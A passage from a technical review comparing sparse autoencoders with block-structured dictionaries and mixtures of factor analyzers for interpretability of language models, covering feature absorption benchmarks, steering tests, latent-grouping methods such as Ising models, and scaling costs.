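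| Measure | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs | SASA | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.6% to 99.7% | 98.7% | Higher |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 21.7% to 37.5% | 11.3% | Lower |
| First-letter absorption, full | 21.4% to 35.0% | 8.7% | Lower |
| Concept-family absorption, mean | 46.4% to 55.2% | 23.9% | Lower |
| Concept-family absorption, full | 25.0% to 29.6% | 10.9% | Lower |
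| Member prediction | Up to 68.9% | 86.2% | Higher |
| Automated interpretability | 86.3% to 88.4% | 83.2% | Higher |

Loss recovered measures faithfulness. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with each model's reconstructions and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. A score of 100% means GPT-2 predicted as well as with its original activations, and 0% means it predicted as badly as with all the activations set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer is extremely destructive, so small differences near 100% matter. SASA falls 1.3 points short of 100% and the SAEs fall 0.3 to 0.4 points short, so SASA's errors increase GPT-2's prediction loss roughly three to four times as much.

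### First-letter absorption

Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S. It activates on "sun" and "sand" but not on "snake", because the direction of a separate latent for "snake" already includes the first-letter information. A researcher who relied on the S latent would miss "snake". This failure is called feature absorption. David Chanin and colleagues built a benchmark that measures it with first letters, since every word's first letter is known.

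The benchmark trains a linear classifier on the activations to find the direction that represents a letter. It then selects up to ten main latents that together predict the letter best, and measures how much of the activation's component along that direction comes from other latents. Mean absorption is the average size of this contribution when the main latents don't account for the whole component. Full absorption is the share of cases in which every main latent is inactive and some other latent contributes at least 40% of the component.

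SASA's advantage on the mean score depends heavily on the settings. Dalili and Mahdavi tried nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, and SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of them. In two of those four, its lead was smaller than the variation between seeds. The combination in the table gave SASA its largest lead. With the same dictionary size but 60 active numbers, BatchTopK did slightly better, at 9.1% against SASA's 10.7%.

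SASA scored best on full absorption in eight of the nine combinations. Its architecture may partly explain this, because the benchmark treats each coordinate of a block as a separate latent. A coordinate normally becomes exactly zero only when its whole block switches off, whereas an SAE latent can switch off alone. SASA's main latents may therefore be zero less often, regardless of what the blocks have learned.

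### Concept families

First letters aren't an obvious case of a multidimensional feature, so Dalili and Mahdavi extended the benchmark to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Here they scored each SASA block as one unit, so the result doesn't depend on the axes inside the block. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations, although its lead over TopK was only half a percentage point with the largest dictionary and 240 active numbers. Its advantage was greatest when few numbers were active. With 24,576 directions and 60 active numbers, its mean absorption was 5.5%, compared with 32.0% for the best SAE.

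SASA's most consistent result is on absorption, but it compares a block of six directions with a latent that has only one. Suppose an SAE has a general month latent and a separate latent for "May" that activates in its place on that word. The benchmark counts this as absorption. If a block contained both directions, the benchmark would not detect the same arrangement, because the block would be active on every month, including May.

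Narrower blocks help to show how much this matters. With 12,288 directions and 120 active numbers, Dalili and Mahdavi varied the number of dimensions per block:

| Dimensions per block | Mean concept-family absorption |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% |
| 4 | 36.0% |
| 6 | 25.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% |

The SAEs scored between 49.7% and 52.2% in the same setting, so two-dimensional blocks were no better than single directions, even though a plane is enough for a ring of weekdays or months. The gain seems to come largely from making each unit bigger, although with 240 active numbers, eight-dimensional blocks did worse than six-dimensional ones. Bigger units could still help a researcher by leaving fewer to inspect, but the gain is weak evidence that the blocks match features of the network. Scoring SAE latents in similar groups of six would show how much SASA's training adds.

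### Telling the members of a family apart

A block that detects weekdays should also indicate which weekday is present. To test this, Dalili and Mahdavi selected one SASA block or up to six SAE latents for each family, then trained a linear classifier on their activations to identify which member of the family was present. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy and the best SAE reached 68.9%. When they allowed four blocks or 24 latents, the gap narrowed, with SASA at 94.8% and the best SAE at 86.7%.

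The rule for selecting latents puts SAEs at a disadvantage. A unit had to be active on at least half of a family's examples, so a latent that responds only to "Monday" could not qualify if the seven days were about equally common. Yet six such latents, each for a different day, would identify all seven days perfectly, because if none of them was active, the day would have to be the seventh.

The rule may have excluded useful latents. In the smaller dictionaries with 30 active numbers, TopK's accuracy was 51.6% with a budget of either six or 24 latents, which suggests that few additional latents qualified. The test shows that a block which detects a family also contains information about its members, but not that SASA represents the members more compactly than an SAE does.

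### Automated interpretability

SASA did worse on AutoInterp, which here tested whether GPT-4o-mini's explanation of a unit could predict when the unit is active. Dalili and Mahdavi sampled 1,000 units from each dictionary and measured a block's activity by its norm.

They suggest that a block with several related meanings is harder to describe in one sentence. For example, one GPT-2 block contains sports, championships and awards, which form three separate clusters in a plot of its codes. AutoInterp would need a description that covers all three, and the block would score no higher for keeping them apart. AutoInterp also doesn't test whether anyone can explain the positions inside a block, which are the main thing a block adds.

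The difference of three to five points is probably too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since Mencattini and colleagues found that AutoInterp often changes in the opposite direction from what their theory predicts. SASA's sports block may be reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because sports, championships and awards look more like three related topics than one continuous feature.

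The blocks at least don't seem to duplicate each other. Among the 500 most active blocks in one GPT-2 dictionary, the largest cosine between two blocks' subspaces had a median of 0.131 across pairs, which is about what two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have.

### Months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

On Mistral-7B, SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published SAE. Full absorption was 4.4% for SASA and 17.0% for the SAE. This comparison is much less controlled, because the SAE had 65,536 latents with 285 active per token, while SASA had 32,768 directions with 80 active. On GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 60 to 240 increased BatchTopK's mean absorption from 9.1% to 32.4%, so the difference in sparsity could explain much of the gap.

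SASA reconstructed Mistral's activations better than a published SAE, explaining 98.6% of the variance against 96.7% and recovering 95.1% of the loss against 94.1%. It used fewer active numbers and half as much training data. But the published SAE was trained with an L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, so these results don't show that SASA would beat a newer SAE.

Dalili and Mahdavi also counted the units that respond to the names of months and found 77 SAE latents but only eight SASA blocks. Each block has eight dimensions, so together they contain 64 directions, which isn't far from 77. Activity still seems more concentrated in SASA, since two of the eight blocks account for most of the blocks' total activity, while the 12 dominant SAE latents account for only 28% of the latents' total.

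The steering experiments are better evidence that the blocks affect the model's predictions. Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". When they removed the part of the activation at the first weekday that lay in the weekday block's subspace, the probability of the model naming a weekday next fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension had no measurable effect, and subtracting a random vector with the same length as the removed part did little harm.

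They also tried to add the concept where it was absent. They replaced the month or weekday with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector from the relevant block. This raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 78.7% and the probability of a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from other blocks, or in random directions, gave a probability of at most 12% at the same strength. Even in sentences written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of a month from 0.6% to 56.8%.

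So the blocks contain directions with a strong and specific effect, but Dalili and Mahdavi didn't run the same tests on an SAE. The vector they added was also an average over the names, so it was a single direction of the kind an SAE latent could supply. A more distinctive test would turn Monday into Tuesday by moving the activation around the ring inside one block. They did change calendar predictions by moving activations around rings, but they found those rings by applying PCA to the activations, not with SASA.

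### What do the regions of an MFA contain?

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, each with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B. They used GPT-5-mini to label a sample of the regions as narrow (one word or a similarly specific pattern) or broad (a theme, such as films).

Larger MFAs had more narrow regions in Gemma, but in Llama most regions remained broad even when there were 32,000 of them. The difference may arise because Gemma's activations are organised more by word and Llama's more by topic.

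The directions within a region often separate different uses of the word or theme. One narrow region in Gemma contains the word "developing". One of its directions promotes words about symptoms, another words about countries, and a third words about testing drugs. Directions in narrow regions concerned grammar and form more often than those in broad regions, although they became more concerned with meaning as the number of regions grew. The labels for directions are less certain than the labels for regions. On a test sample, the human annotators agreed perfectly on whether a region was narrow or broad, but they agreed much less about the directions, with an average kappa of 0.29 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect).

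### Is the interpretable fraction a fair comparison?

The most striking number in favour of the MFA is its interpretable fraction of 0.96, compared with 0.29 for published SAEs. Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and wrote each reconstruction as a sum of parts $v_i$. They then calculated

$$\text{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}} \|v_i\|_2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|_2} .$$

An MFA reconstruction has only two parts, the centroid and the offset, while an SAE reconstruction has one for each active latent, often dozens.

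The problem is that the comparison used different tests of interpretability for the two methods. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether a short description from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, was relevant to the token and its context. A latent could fail because the description was poor, even if a person looking at examples would have understood it. The test for the MFA's offset didn't require a written description. People looked at the ten activations with the closest positions in the same region and the ten with the most distant positions. The offset passed if the token shared a clear concept with its neighbours that was weak or absent in the distant group.

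Many ways of arranging activations might pass the neighbour test, since language models tend to place similar uses of a word close together. Applying the test to plain K-means clusters, or to the combined code of an SAE, would show whether the MFA adds anything.

The weighting also raises the MFA's score. If the centroid has length 10 and the offset has length 4, an interpretable centroid is enough for a score of 0.71, even when nobody can make sense of the offset. The centroid also includes whatever is common to all activations, which counts as interpretable along with the rest of the centroid.

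The fraction also leaves out anything a method fails to reconstruct. At the earlier layer of Gemma, the MFA with 8,000 regions had a mean squared error of 0.896, while the SAE's was 0.592. Shafran and colleagues say the SAEs had lower errors in every setting, but their table contradicts this at two of the four layers. At the earlier layer of Llama, the table lists an error for the MFA that is about a fifth of the SAE's. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bhalla and colleagues, whose MFA explained far less of the variance in one layer of the same model than their SAEs did.

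An MFA seems to give a much shorter explanation than an SAE, with parts that usually make sense in context. But the comparison can't show that an MFA is three times as interpretable.

### Finding the variables that a model uses

Causal localization tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls a particular answer. For instance, changing the part that represents a city's continent should change what the model says about the continent. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks from an existing benchmark, RAVEL, which covers the continent, country and language associated with a city, and MCQA, which covers the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

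For the MFA and the SAEs, training selects a small set of the dictionary's units, and the test intervenes only on those units. DAS, a supervised method, instead learns the relevant directions from labels.

| Model and task | SAE | PCA | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
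| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for this comparison, smaller than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions. They trained them on the benchmark's own training examples and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs came from large general-purpose collections, so they had to represent all kinds of text. Some of the gap probably comes from the MFAs' specialisation.

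The value of having several regions also varies by task. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer without regions scored the same as the MFA. On multiple choice it scored only about 35%, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the MFA. Restricting the MFA to its centroids had little effect on RAVEL in Gemma but halved the multiple-choice score, from 80% to 39%. Either regions or offsets are enough to recover information about cities, but recovering the position of the correct answer seems to need both, which is the best evidence here for the MFA's local structure.

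### Steering towards a region

Shafran and colleagues also steered both models by moving activations towards an MFA centroid or by adding the direction of an SAE latent. They generated eight continuations of "I think that" at each of 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The final score for each centroid or latent was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength, which is high only if both ratings are high.

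In most settings, the MFA steered better than the SAEs and than a simple supervised method that uses the average difference between activations with and without a concept. Its median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, where the earlier layer was an exception. The MFA scored higher because its output matched the concept better, though the output was slightly less fluent on average. Larger MFAs didn't consistently steer better.

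Prompting, which means telling the model which concept to discuss, and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, still beat every unsupervised method, including steering with a region or a latent. These results give little reason to choose unsupervised dictionaries for making a model discuss a known topic, though they can still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to ask about.

The test may also suit centroids particularly well. Moving an activation halfway to a centroid replaces half of it with the typical activation for a topic. This loses little after "I think that", which provides very little context, but in the middle of a long conversation it could erase information about the language, the speaker or the question under discussion. Adding a latent's direction leaves the rest of the activation in place. When Shafran and colleagues added the centroids instead of moving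 activations towards them, the average score on a pilot sample roughly halved, from 0.24 to 0.12, below the SAEs' 0.195.

### Does block sparsity suit language?

Fel and colleagues tested their block featurizers only on vision models and doubt that the design carries over to language models. They expect a mismatch like the one between an SAE and a mixture of manifolds, because they think other kinds of structure matter in language besides multidimensional features. They say that the unit of a dictionary should change where the geometry is hierarchical, temporal, overlapping or compositional. In support, they cite temporal SAEs and *Priors in Time*, which both use information from other tokens. SASA treats each token separately, as a standard SAE does.

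SASA's results partly resolve this doubt. Blocks can be trained on language models without special adjustment for time, some contain recognisable families, and the Mistral experiments show that blocks affect the model's output. The ring of months inside a single Mistral block is probably the clearest example of the geometry that blocks should capture. The similar ring in GPT-2 is less convincing, because Dalili and Mahdavi drew it with a projection fitted to the calendar. With six coordinates and only twelve months, such a fit would explain about half the variance even for random points.

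The reconstruction results are more consistent with the doubt. In dictionaries of 12,288 directions, SASA recovered 98.5% of the loss with 20 active six-dimensional blocks, while a TopK SAE recovered 98.7% with only 30 active latents. With 40 active blocks, SASA reached 99.3%, between TopK's 99.2% with 60 latents and 99.5% with 120. So a six-dimensional block preserved GPT-2's predictions only about as well as one to three single latents.

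The SAE gives slightly better predictions with less than half as many bits. Its 30 latents take about 510 bits, while the 20 blocks take about 1,120. These totals count 7 bits for each SAE latent and 8 for each signed coordinate, plus the bits needed to identify the active units. On DINOv3, however, Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions.

This calculation also has weaknesses. It gives every coordinate the same precision, although some may be close to zero and need fewer bits. It also measures the effect on predictions, while the DINOv3 study measured error in the activations. SASA's lower score could come from poor training, poor block selection, or a mismatch with language. Running the DINOv3 sweep on a language model would be a much better test, but neither group reports doing so.

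The MFA results suggest that a dictionary could match language models better if some of its directions depended on another feature. In the region for "developing", the useful directions separate symptoms, countries and drugs, a distinction that makes sense mainly once the word is known. A block has the same directions wherever it is active, so it has no built-in way to represent this dependence. But an MFA has trouble adding independent features together, so it isn't an obvious replacement.

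Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* takes a position between these views. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block featurizers of Fel and colleagues, found manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B by clustering the features of a standard SAE. It doesn't consider this the most efficient method, and says it is developing new architectures to find manifolds.

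## Should structure be imposed in training or found by grouping latents afterwards?

Blocks did better than grouped latents in a direct comparison on planted manifolds, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a language model. Grouping means keeping a standard SAE and looking for sets of latents that together represent one manifold, as Goodfire did with Llama-3.1-8B. How well this can work depends on how the SAE divides the manifold among its latents.

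### Capture, shattering and dilution

In their work on concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to within an error $\varepsilon$ if one small set of latents $S^*$ reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The set must be the same for every point and can have no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle.

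An SAE can instead tile the manifold with local latents. In the purest form, shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and the active latent changes as the point moves from one stretch to the next. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and these sets overlap along the manifold, but no small set covers the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction leads to capture under certain conditions. Suppose the manifold spans $k$ dimensions and the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly the same subspace. Suppose also that the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is less than

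$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within $\lambda$, those $k$ directions capture the manifold to within a constant times $\lambda$. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for a six-dimensional subspace.

The theorem shows that capture is possible, but real SAEs are unlikely to meet its conditions. It assumes that the dictionary already contains the right basis, which is most of what a researcher wants to find out. The limit on cosines also excludes tiling, because latents that cover neighbouring stretches of a manifold have similar directions. With twelve directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of directions linked by cosines of at least 0.5. That dictionary therefore fails the condition for any manifold that spans more than a line.

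The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit, which can use negative coefficients. With nonnegative coefficients, two latents can't cover a circle around the origin, however good the dictionary is. The theorem applies only to points on a single manifold, with no other features active.

### How strong is the evidence for dilution?

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of four shapes, drawn from 48 shapes embedded in a 128-dimensional space. They measured how well they could reconstruct a shape's contribution from as many latents as the shape has dimensions. The score peaked with about four active latents. As more latents became active, more redundant ones responded to each shape.

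The paper calls the peak capture, but this is hard to reconcile with its definition. Four of these shapes have a total of about ten dimensions on average, so four active latents can't provide a full basis for each. Different latents for the same shape may have been active on different inputs.

For Llama-3.1-8B, they wrote or collected texts that vary in one respect, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 and reconstructed each manifold by adding latents one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold spans. Individual latents also responded to limited parts of a manifold, such as cold weather or a single weekday.

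This is good evidence that the SAEs don't capture these manifolds compactly, but it may overstate the fragmentation. The weekday prompts also mention a time, so some of the extra latents could describe the time instead of the day. Among the latents for years, many followed the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others followed the decade. The last digit and the decade are independent in an even sample of years, so by the reducibility test of Engels and colleagues, they could be two features that the SAE correctly separated.

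### The Ising method, step by step

Since one activation can involve several manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues group the latents instead of the activations, using only the SAE's codes.

They begin by replacing each latent's value with $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't. To these they fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

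The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how latents $i$ and $j$ are related given the states of all the other latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives any further information about the other.

For example, suppose a "cooking" latent is active half the time, and an "onion" latent and an "oven" latent each match its state 90% of the time, independently of each other. Onion and oven then have a correlation of 0.64, although nothing links them except cooking. The Ising model gives each a coupling of about 1.1 with cooking and zero with each other, whereas plain co-activation would have linked all three.

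The model can do this only if the SAE has a latent for the common cause. Without the cooking latent, the coupling between onion and oven would be about 0.76, and they would look directly related.

Next, the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, divides the latents into groups with strong couplings within them and weak ones between them. It ignores the sign of each coupling, so it can group the latents of a shattered manifold, which have negative couplings because they are rarely active together.

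| How the SAE represents the manifold | Number of latents | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions spanned | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed |

Finally, PCA on each group's codes shows whether a few axes account for most of the variation, as they should if the group represents a low-dimensional manifold. To see the shape, Bhalla and colleagues projected the original activations onto the span of the group's directions. For weekdays and colours, this projection showed the known geometry more faithfully than plotting the codes or the group's partial reconstruction.

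The method works least well under dilution, the regime trained SAEs seem to be in. According to Bhalla and colleagues, capture and shattering produce well-defined communities, but the mixed couplings of dilution don't, so the PCA check has to remove bad groups.

Negative couplings are also weak evidence for grouping rare latents. A latent for "Tuesday" and one for a closing bracket in computer code are unrelated, but they are hardly ever active on the same token. If each is active on one token in 1,000, they would coincide by chance only once in a million tokens. Telling real exclusion from chance therefore takes a lot of text, and the model must then account for the exclusion through other latents.

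### What did it find in Llama?

Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. Temperature, colour and political bias appeared as separate groups, matching manifolds the researchers had already found with labelled texts. Another group, which they had not found before, arranges scientific statements by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is.

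So grouping can find geometry that nobody specified in advance. Goodfire shows a few more examples and says its researchers were surprised by how rich and specific they were. But we can't tell from selected examples what fraction of the groups contain a real manifold, or how many manifolds the method misses. Intervening on the uncertainty group would also help show whether Llama uses it.

Groups may be more reproducible than single latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes matched much better when the comparison was limited to points on one known manifold. Different SAEs may therefore divide up the same geometry in different ways, though this doesn't show that the Ising method would find the same groups in each.

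### Why not just group similar directions?

Engels and colleagues used a simpler method in 2024. They clustered decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from one cluster at a time, and looked for shapes that were hard to reduce to separate features. In GPT-2, they ranked 1,000 clusters by how irreducible they seemed. The weekday cluster came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another reasonable ranking, months dropped to 105th, so a researcher who checked only the top of the list could have missed them.

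Grouping latents by cosine similarity works best when an SAE has split a feature into many pieces. Suppose we link directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treat each connected set as a cluster. Six latents evenly spaced around a circle form one cluster, because neighbours have a cosine of exactly 0.5. With five latents, the cosine falls to 0.31 and none of them are linked. Two perpendicular latents that capture the whole plane are the most compact solution, but the method doesn't group them because their cosine is zero.

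The calendar clusters may have been easier to find than a flat ring would be. Engels and colleagues noticed that the main axis of each cluster measures strength and the circle appears in the next two axes, so the whole shape is more like a cone. Latents that share the strength axis point in more similar directions than latents spread around a flat circle.

Researchers had also grouped latents by co-activation before the Ising method. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders (2024)* describes "feature families", each with a parent latent, built from a graph of latents that are often active together. It points out that a family can be treated as a linear subspace.

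Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents, using three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Decoder similarity and the correlation between latents' values failed to separate the three groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, both separated them clearly. The test used only nine latents, chosen using labels, so it can't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation over the much simpler co-activation measure.

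Direction clustering still has some of the best causal evidence for any grouping method. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the weekday in the question by moving its activation around a circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average. They scored each change by the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a more negative score is better. In layer 8, a plane found by clustering SAE latents scored −2.01, close to the −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to labelled activations. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the fitted plane scored 0.03.

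They still needed labels to fit the circle within the SAE plane, but this does test whether position inside a group matters. SASA's learned blocks have not yet been tested in this way.

### Which comparisons exist?

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the two approaches directly. They trained a block featurizer and an SAE on planted manifolds, then grouped the SAE's latents with two methods that use firing statistics. One was based on partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two latents after accounting for the others. When features appeared independently, the block featurizer did better, but grouping worked "quite decently". They warn that grouping may merge features that often appear together.

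Partial correlation resembles an Ising coupling, but it suits normally distributed variables, and SAE codes are mostly zeros, so the Ising method might do better. This would be easy to check, because Bhalla and colleagues have already used the Ising method to recover all their planted shapes from SAE codes.

The larger benchmark by Fel and colleagues doesn't settle this question, because it scored the SAE on only a few latents per feature. A group found afterwards can include every latent that covers part of the manifold, so a grouped SAE could score higher.

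For language models, the closest comparison uses a different kind of trained subspace. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate the activation space and divide it into perpendicular subspaces, choosing the rotation so that every activation has a close neighbour within each subspace. In GPT-2 Small, they change one piece of information in the input, such as the previous token, and copy the resulting change into the model one subspace at a time. If a subspace holds that information, copying the change in that subspace alone should produce most of the effect.

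The concentration score ranges from 0, when an effect is spread evenly over the subspaces, to nearly 1, when it is confined to one. The trained subspaces averaged 0.71 and subspaces from clusters of SAE features averaged 0.56, while PCA reached at most 0.38. Before adjusting for the size of the subspaces, the SAE clusters scored highest on two of the five tests.

This favours training, but it doesn't test block dictionaries. The trained subspaces are all perpendicular, and their dimensions add up to the activation's dimension, so they can't represent superposition between subspaces. The SAE clusters also had to use the subspace sizes chosen for the trained partition. Dalili and Mahdavi compared a block dictionary with SAEs on language models, but they selected SAE latents using labels rather than grouping them without supervision. A fair test would train a block dictionary and an SAE on the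 same activations, group the SAE's latents without labels, and compare the two at equal description length.

### Choosing between them

Grouping latents afterwards is the obvious first choice when a good SAE already exists, because a researcher can try several groupings without retraining. A group can also have any number of latents, while a block featurizer needs a block size before training.

Grouping latents after training can require substantial extra computation, since a full Ising model of 32,768 latents has about 537 million couplings. More importantly, grouping doesn't correct the SAE's errors. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues used for discovery explained 86% of the variance, and grouping its latents cannot recover the other 14%. Projecting the original activations onto a group's span can recover some of what the codes lost, but it also picks up any other feature that overlaps with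 that span.

Blocks give a researcher the subspace and the position within it as soon as training ends. As Fel and colleagues point out, an SAE's fragments need another round of analysis first. But blocks assume that each direction belongs to only one block. If weekdays and months share a "calendar" direction, the dictionary has to store it twice or give it a block of its own. The Louvain algorithm similarly puts each latent in exactly one group. Bhalla and colleagues say that latents responding to several things blur the groups, and call grouping "a workaround, not a solution".

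Blocks don't always remove the need for grouping, since a feature is often split between two or more of them. The two approaches could be combined by training small blocks and then grouping those that represent the same feature. Block size would then matter less, and there would be fewer units to group than in an SAE with the same number of directions. But the activation statistics would have to show which blocks belong together, and blocks that split a feature may be no easier to match than diluted latents.

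## How well do structured dictionaries scale?

The papers that introduced these designs describe dictionaries about as large as a typical SAE, but far smaller than the largest SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with up to 49,152 directions on GPT-2 Small. Fel and colleagues used up to 32,768 blocks on DINOv3. Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs with up to 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations per MFA.

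| Dictionary | Units | Vectors in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| SASA, GPT-2 Small | 8,192 blocks of 6 dimensions | 49,152 |
| SASA, Mistral-7B | 4,096 blocks of 8 dimensions | 32,768 |
| BSF, DINOv3 | 32,768 blocks of 4 dimensions | 131,072 |
| MFA, Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 regions with 10 loadings | 352,000, including centroids |

For comparison, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The millions in the title seem to be a total over many layers and positions in the network. Gao and colleagues trained a single SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, over 100 times as many directions as the largest BSF has.

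### Does the advantage last in wider dictionaries?

SASA's clearest advantage over SAEs is its lower absorption on concept families, but this advantage shrank as the dictionaries grew. The table shows how many percentage points lower SASA's mean absorption was than the best SAE's.

| Directions | 60 active numbers | 120 active numbers | 240 active numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 37.9 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
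| 24,576 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| 49,152 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 0.5 |

Three widths are too few to extrapolate from, some of the SAE scores vary by ten points or more between seeds, and first-letter absorption shows no clear trend. But Fel and colleagues also found that the advantage of blocks shrinks as width grows, for reconstruction on DINOv3. The advantage could therefore be quite small at the width of the largest SAEs.

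Adding regions to the MFAs lowered their error only slowly. At the earlier Gemma layer, the mean squared error fell from 1.098 with 1,000 regions to 0.896 with 8,000 and 0.800 with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, although the first step multiplied the number of regions by eight and the second by only four. Each doubling lowered the error by about 6.6% in the first step and 5.5% in the second. At the later Gemma layer, each doubling lowered it by about 5% in the first step and 2% in the second. On a single circle, doubling the number of local lines would divide the squared error by 16. We would expect the slower improvement in the MFAs if their regions have to cover many combinations of features.

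Steering didn't improve consistently with more regions either. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra regions mainly split broad concepts into narrower ones. They also point out that an activation unlike anything in the training data may fit no region well, and that adding regions won't necessarily help.

### Parameters and memory

A block of directions takes as much memory as the same number of single latents. SASA's dictionary for Mistral-7B has 32,768 directions with 4,096 entries each, and its encoder is the same size, so the two together have about 268 million parameters. Storing these in 32-bit precision, along with their gradients and the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps, takes about 4.3 GB. Dalili and Mahdavi used one 80 GB GPU for each training run. The Grassmannian BSF needs half as many parameters per direction, because its encoder reuses the decoder.

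The nuclear-norm penalty takes little compute, even though each block's reconstruction map is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The map's nonzero singular values are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of the 8-by-8 matrix $(D_g^\top D_g)(E_g E_g^\top)$.

Matching the number of units in the largest SAEs would be much harder. For activations with as many dimensions as Mistral's, 16 million single latents would take about 131 billion parameters, and 16 million three-dimensional blocks would take about 393 billion. A block dictionary might need far fewer units if many SAE latents are fragments of the same features, but we don't know how many are.

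Each region of an MFA has many parameters, so an MFA with 32,000 regions for Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 billion. Usually only one region matters for reconstructing an activation, but the MFA has to calculate the activation's density under every region to find it. That takes about as much computation as running the encoder of an SAE with 352,000 latents.

### Is data the bottleneck?

Dictionaries are trained on activations, which are produced by running the language model. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing Mistral-7B activations for a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them. They conclude that producing the data takes most of the time.

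This ratio depends heavily on the setup. They ran all 32 layers of the model to get activations that are available after the eighth. Stopping there should lower the ratio to about six. The ratio also falls as the dictionary grows, because training time is roughly proportional to the number of directions. With 16 million directions, training would take about 20 times as long as running all 32 layers. Researchers can also reuse activations, as Fel and colleagues did by making three passes over theirs.

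Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that fragmentation increases the amount of data needed. Suppose an SAE has split one feature over $N$ directions, and each activation goes to the closest one. If every direction is to receive at least one example with probability $1 - \delta$, the number of activations must be at least

$$(N-1)\log\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta} .$$

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take a long time to collect. For 1,000 directions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 9,800 activations. When only one latent can be active at a time, the covering bound makes $N$, and therefore the data requirement, grow exponentially with the feature's dimension $d$.

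To estimate the feature's subspace instead, they prove that it is enough to have

$$n \ge 128\, d^2 \log\!\left(\frac{2L}{\delta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

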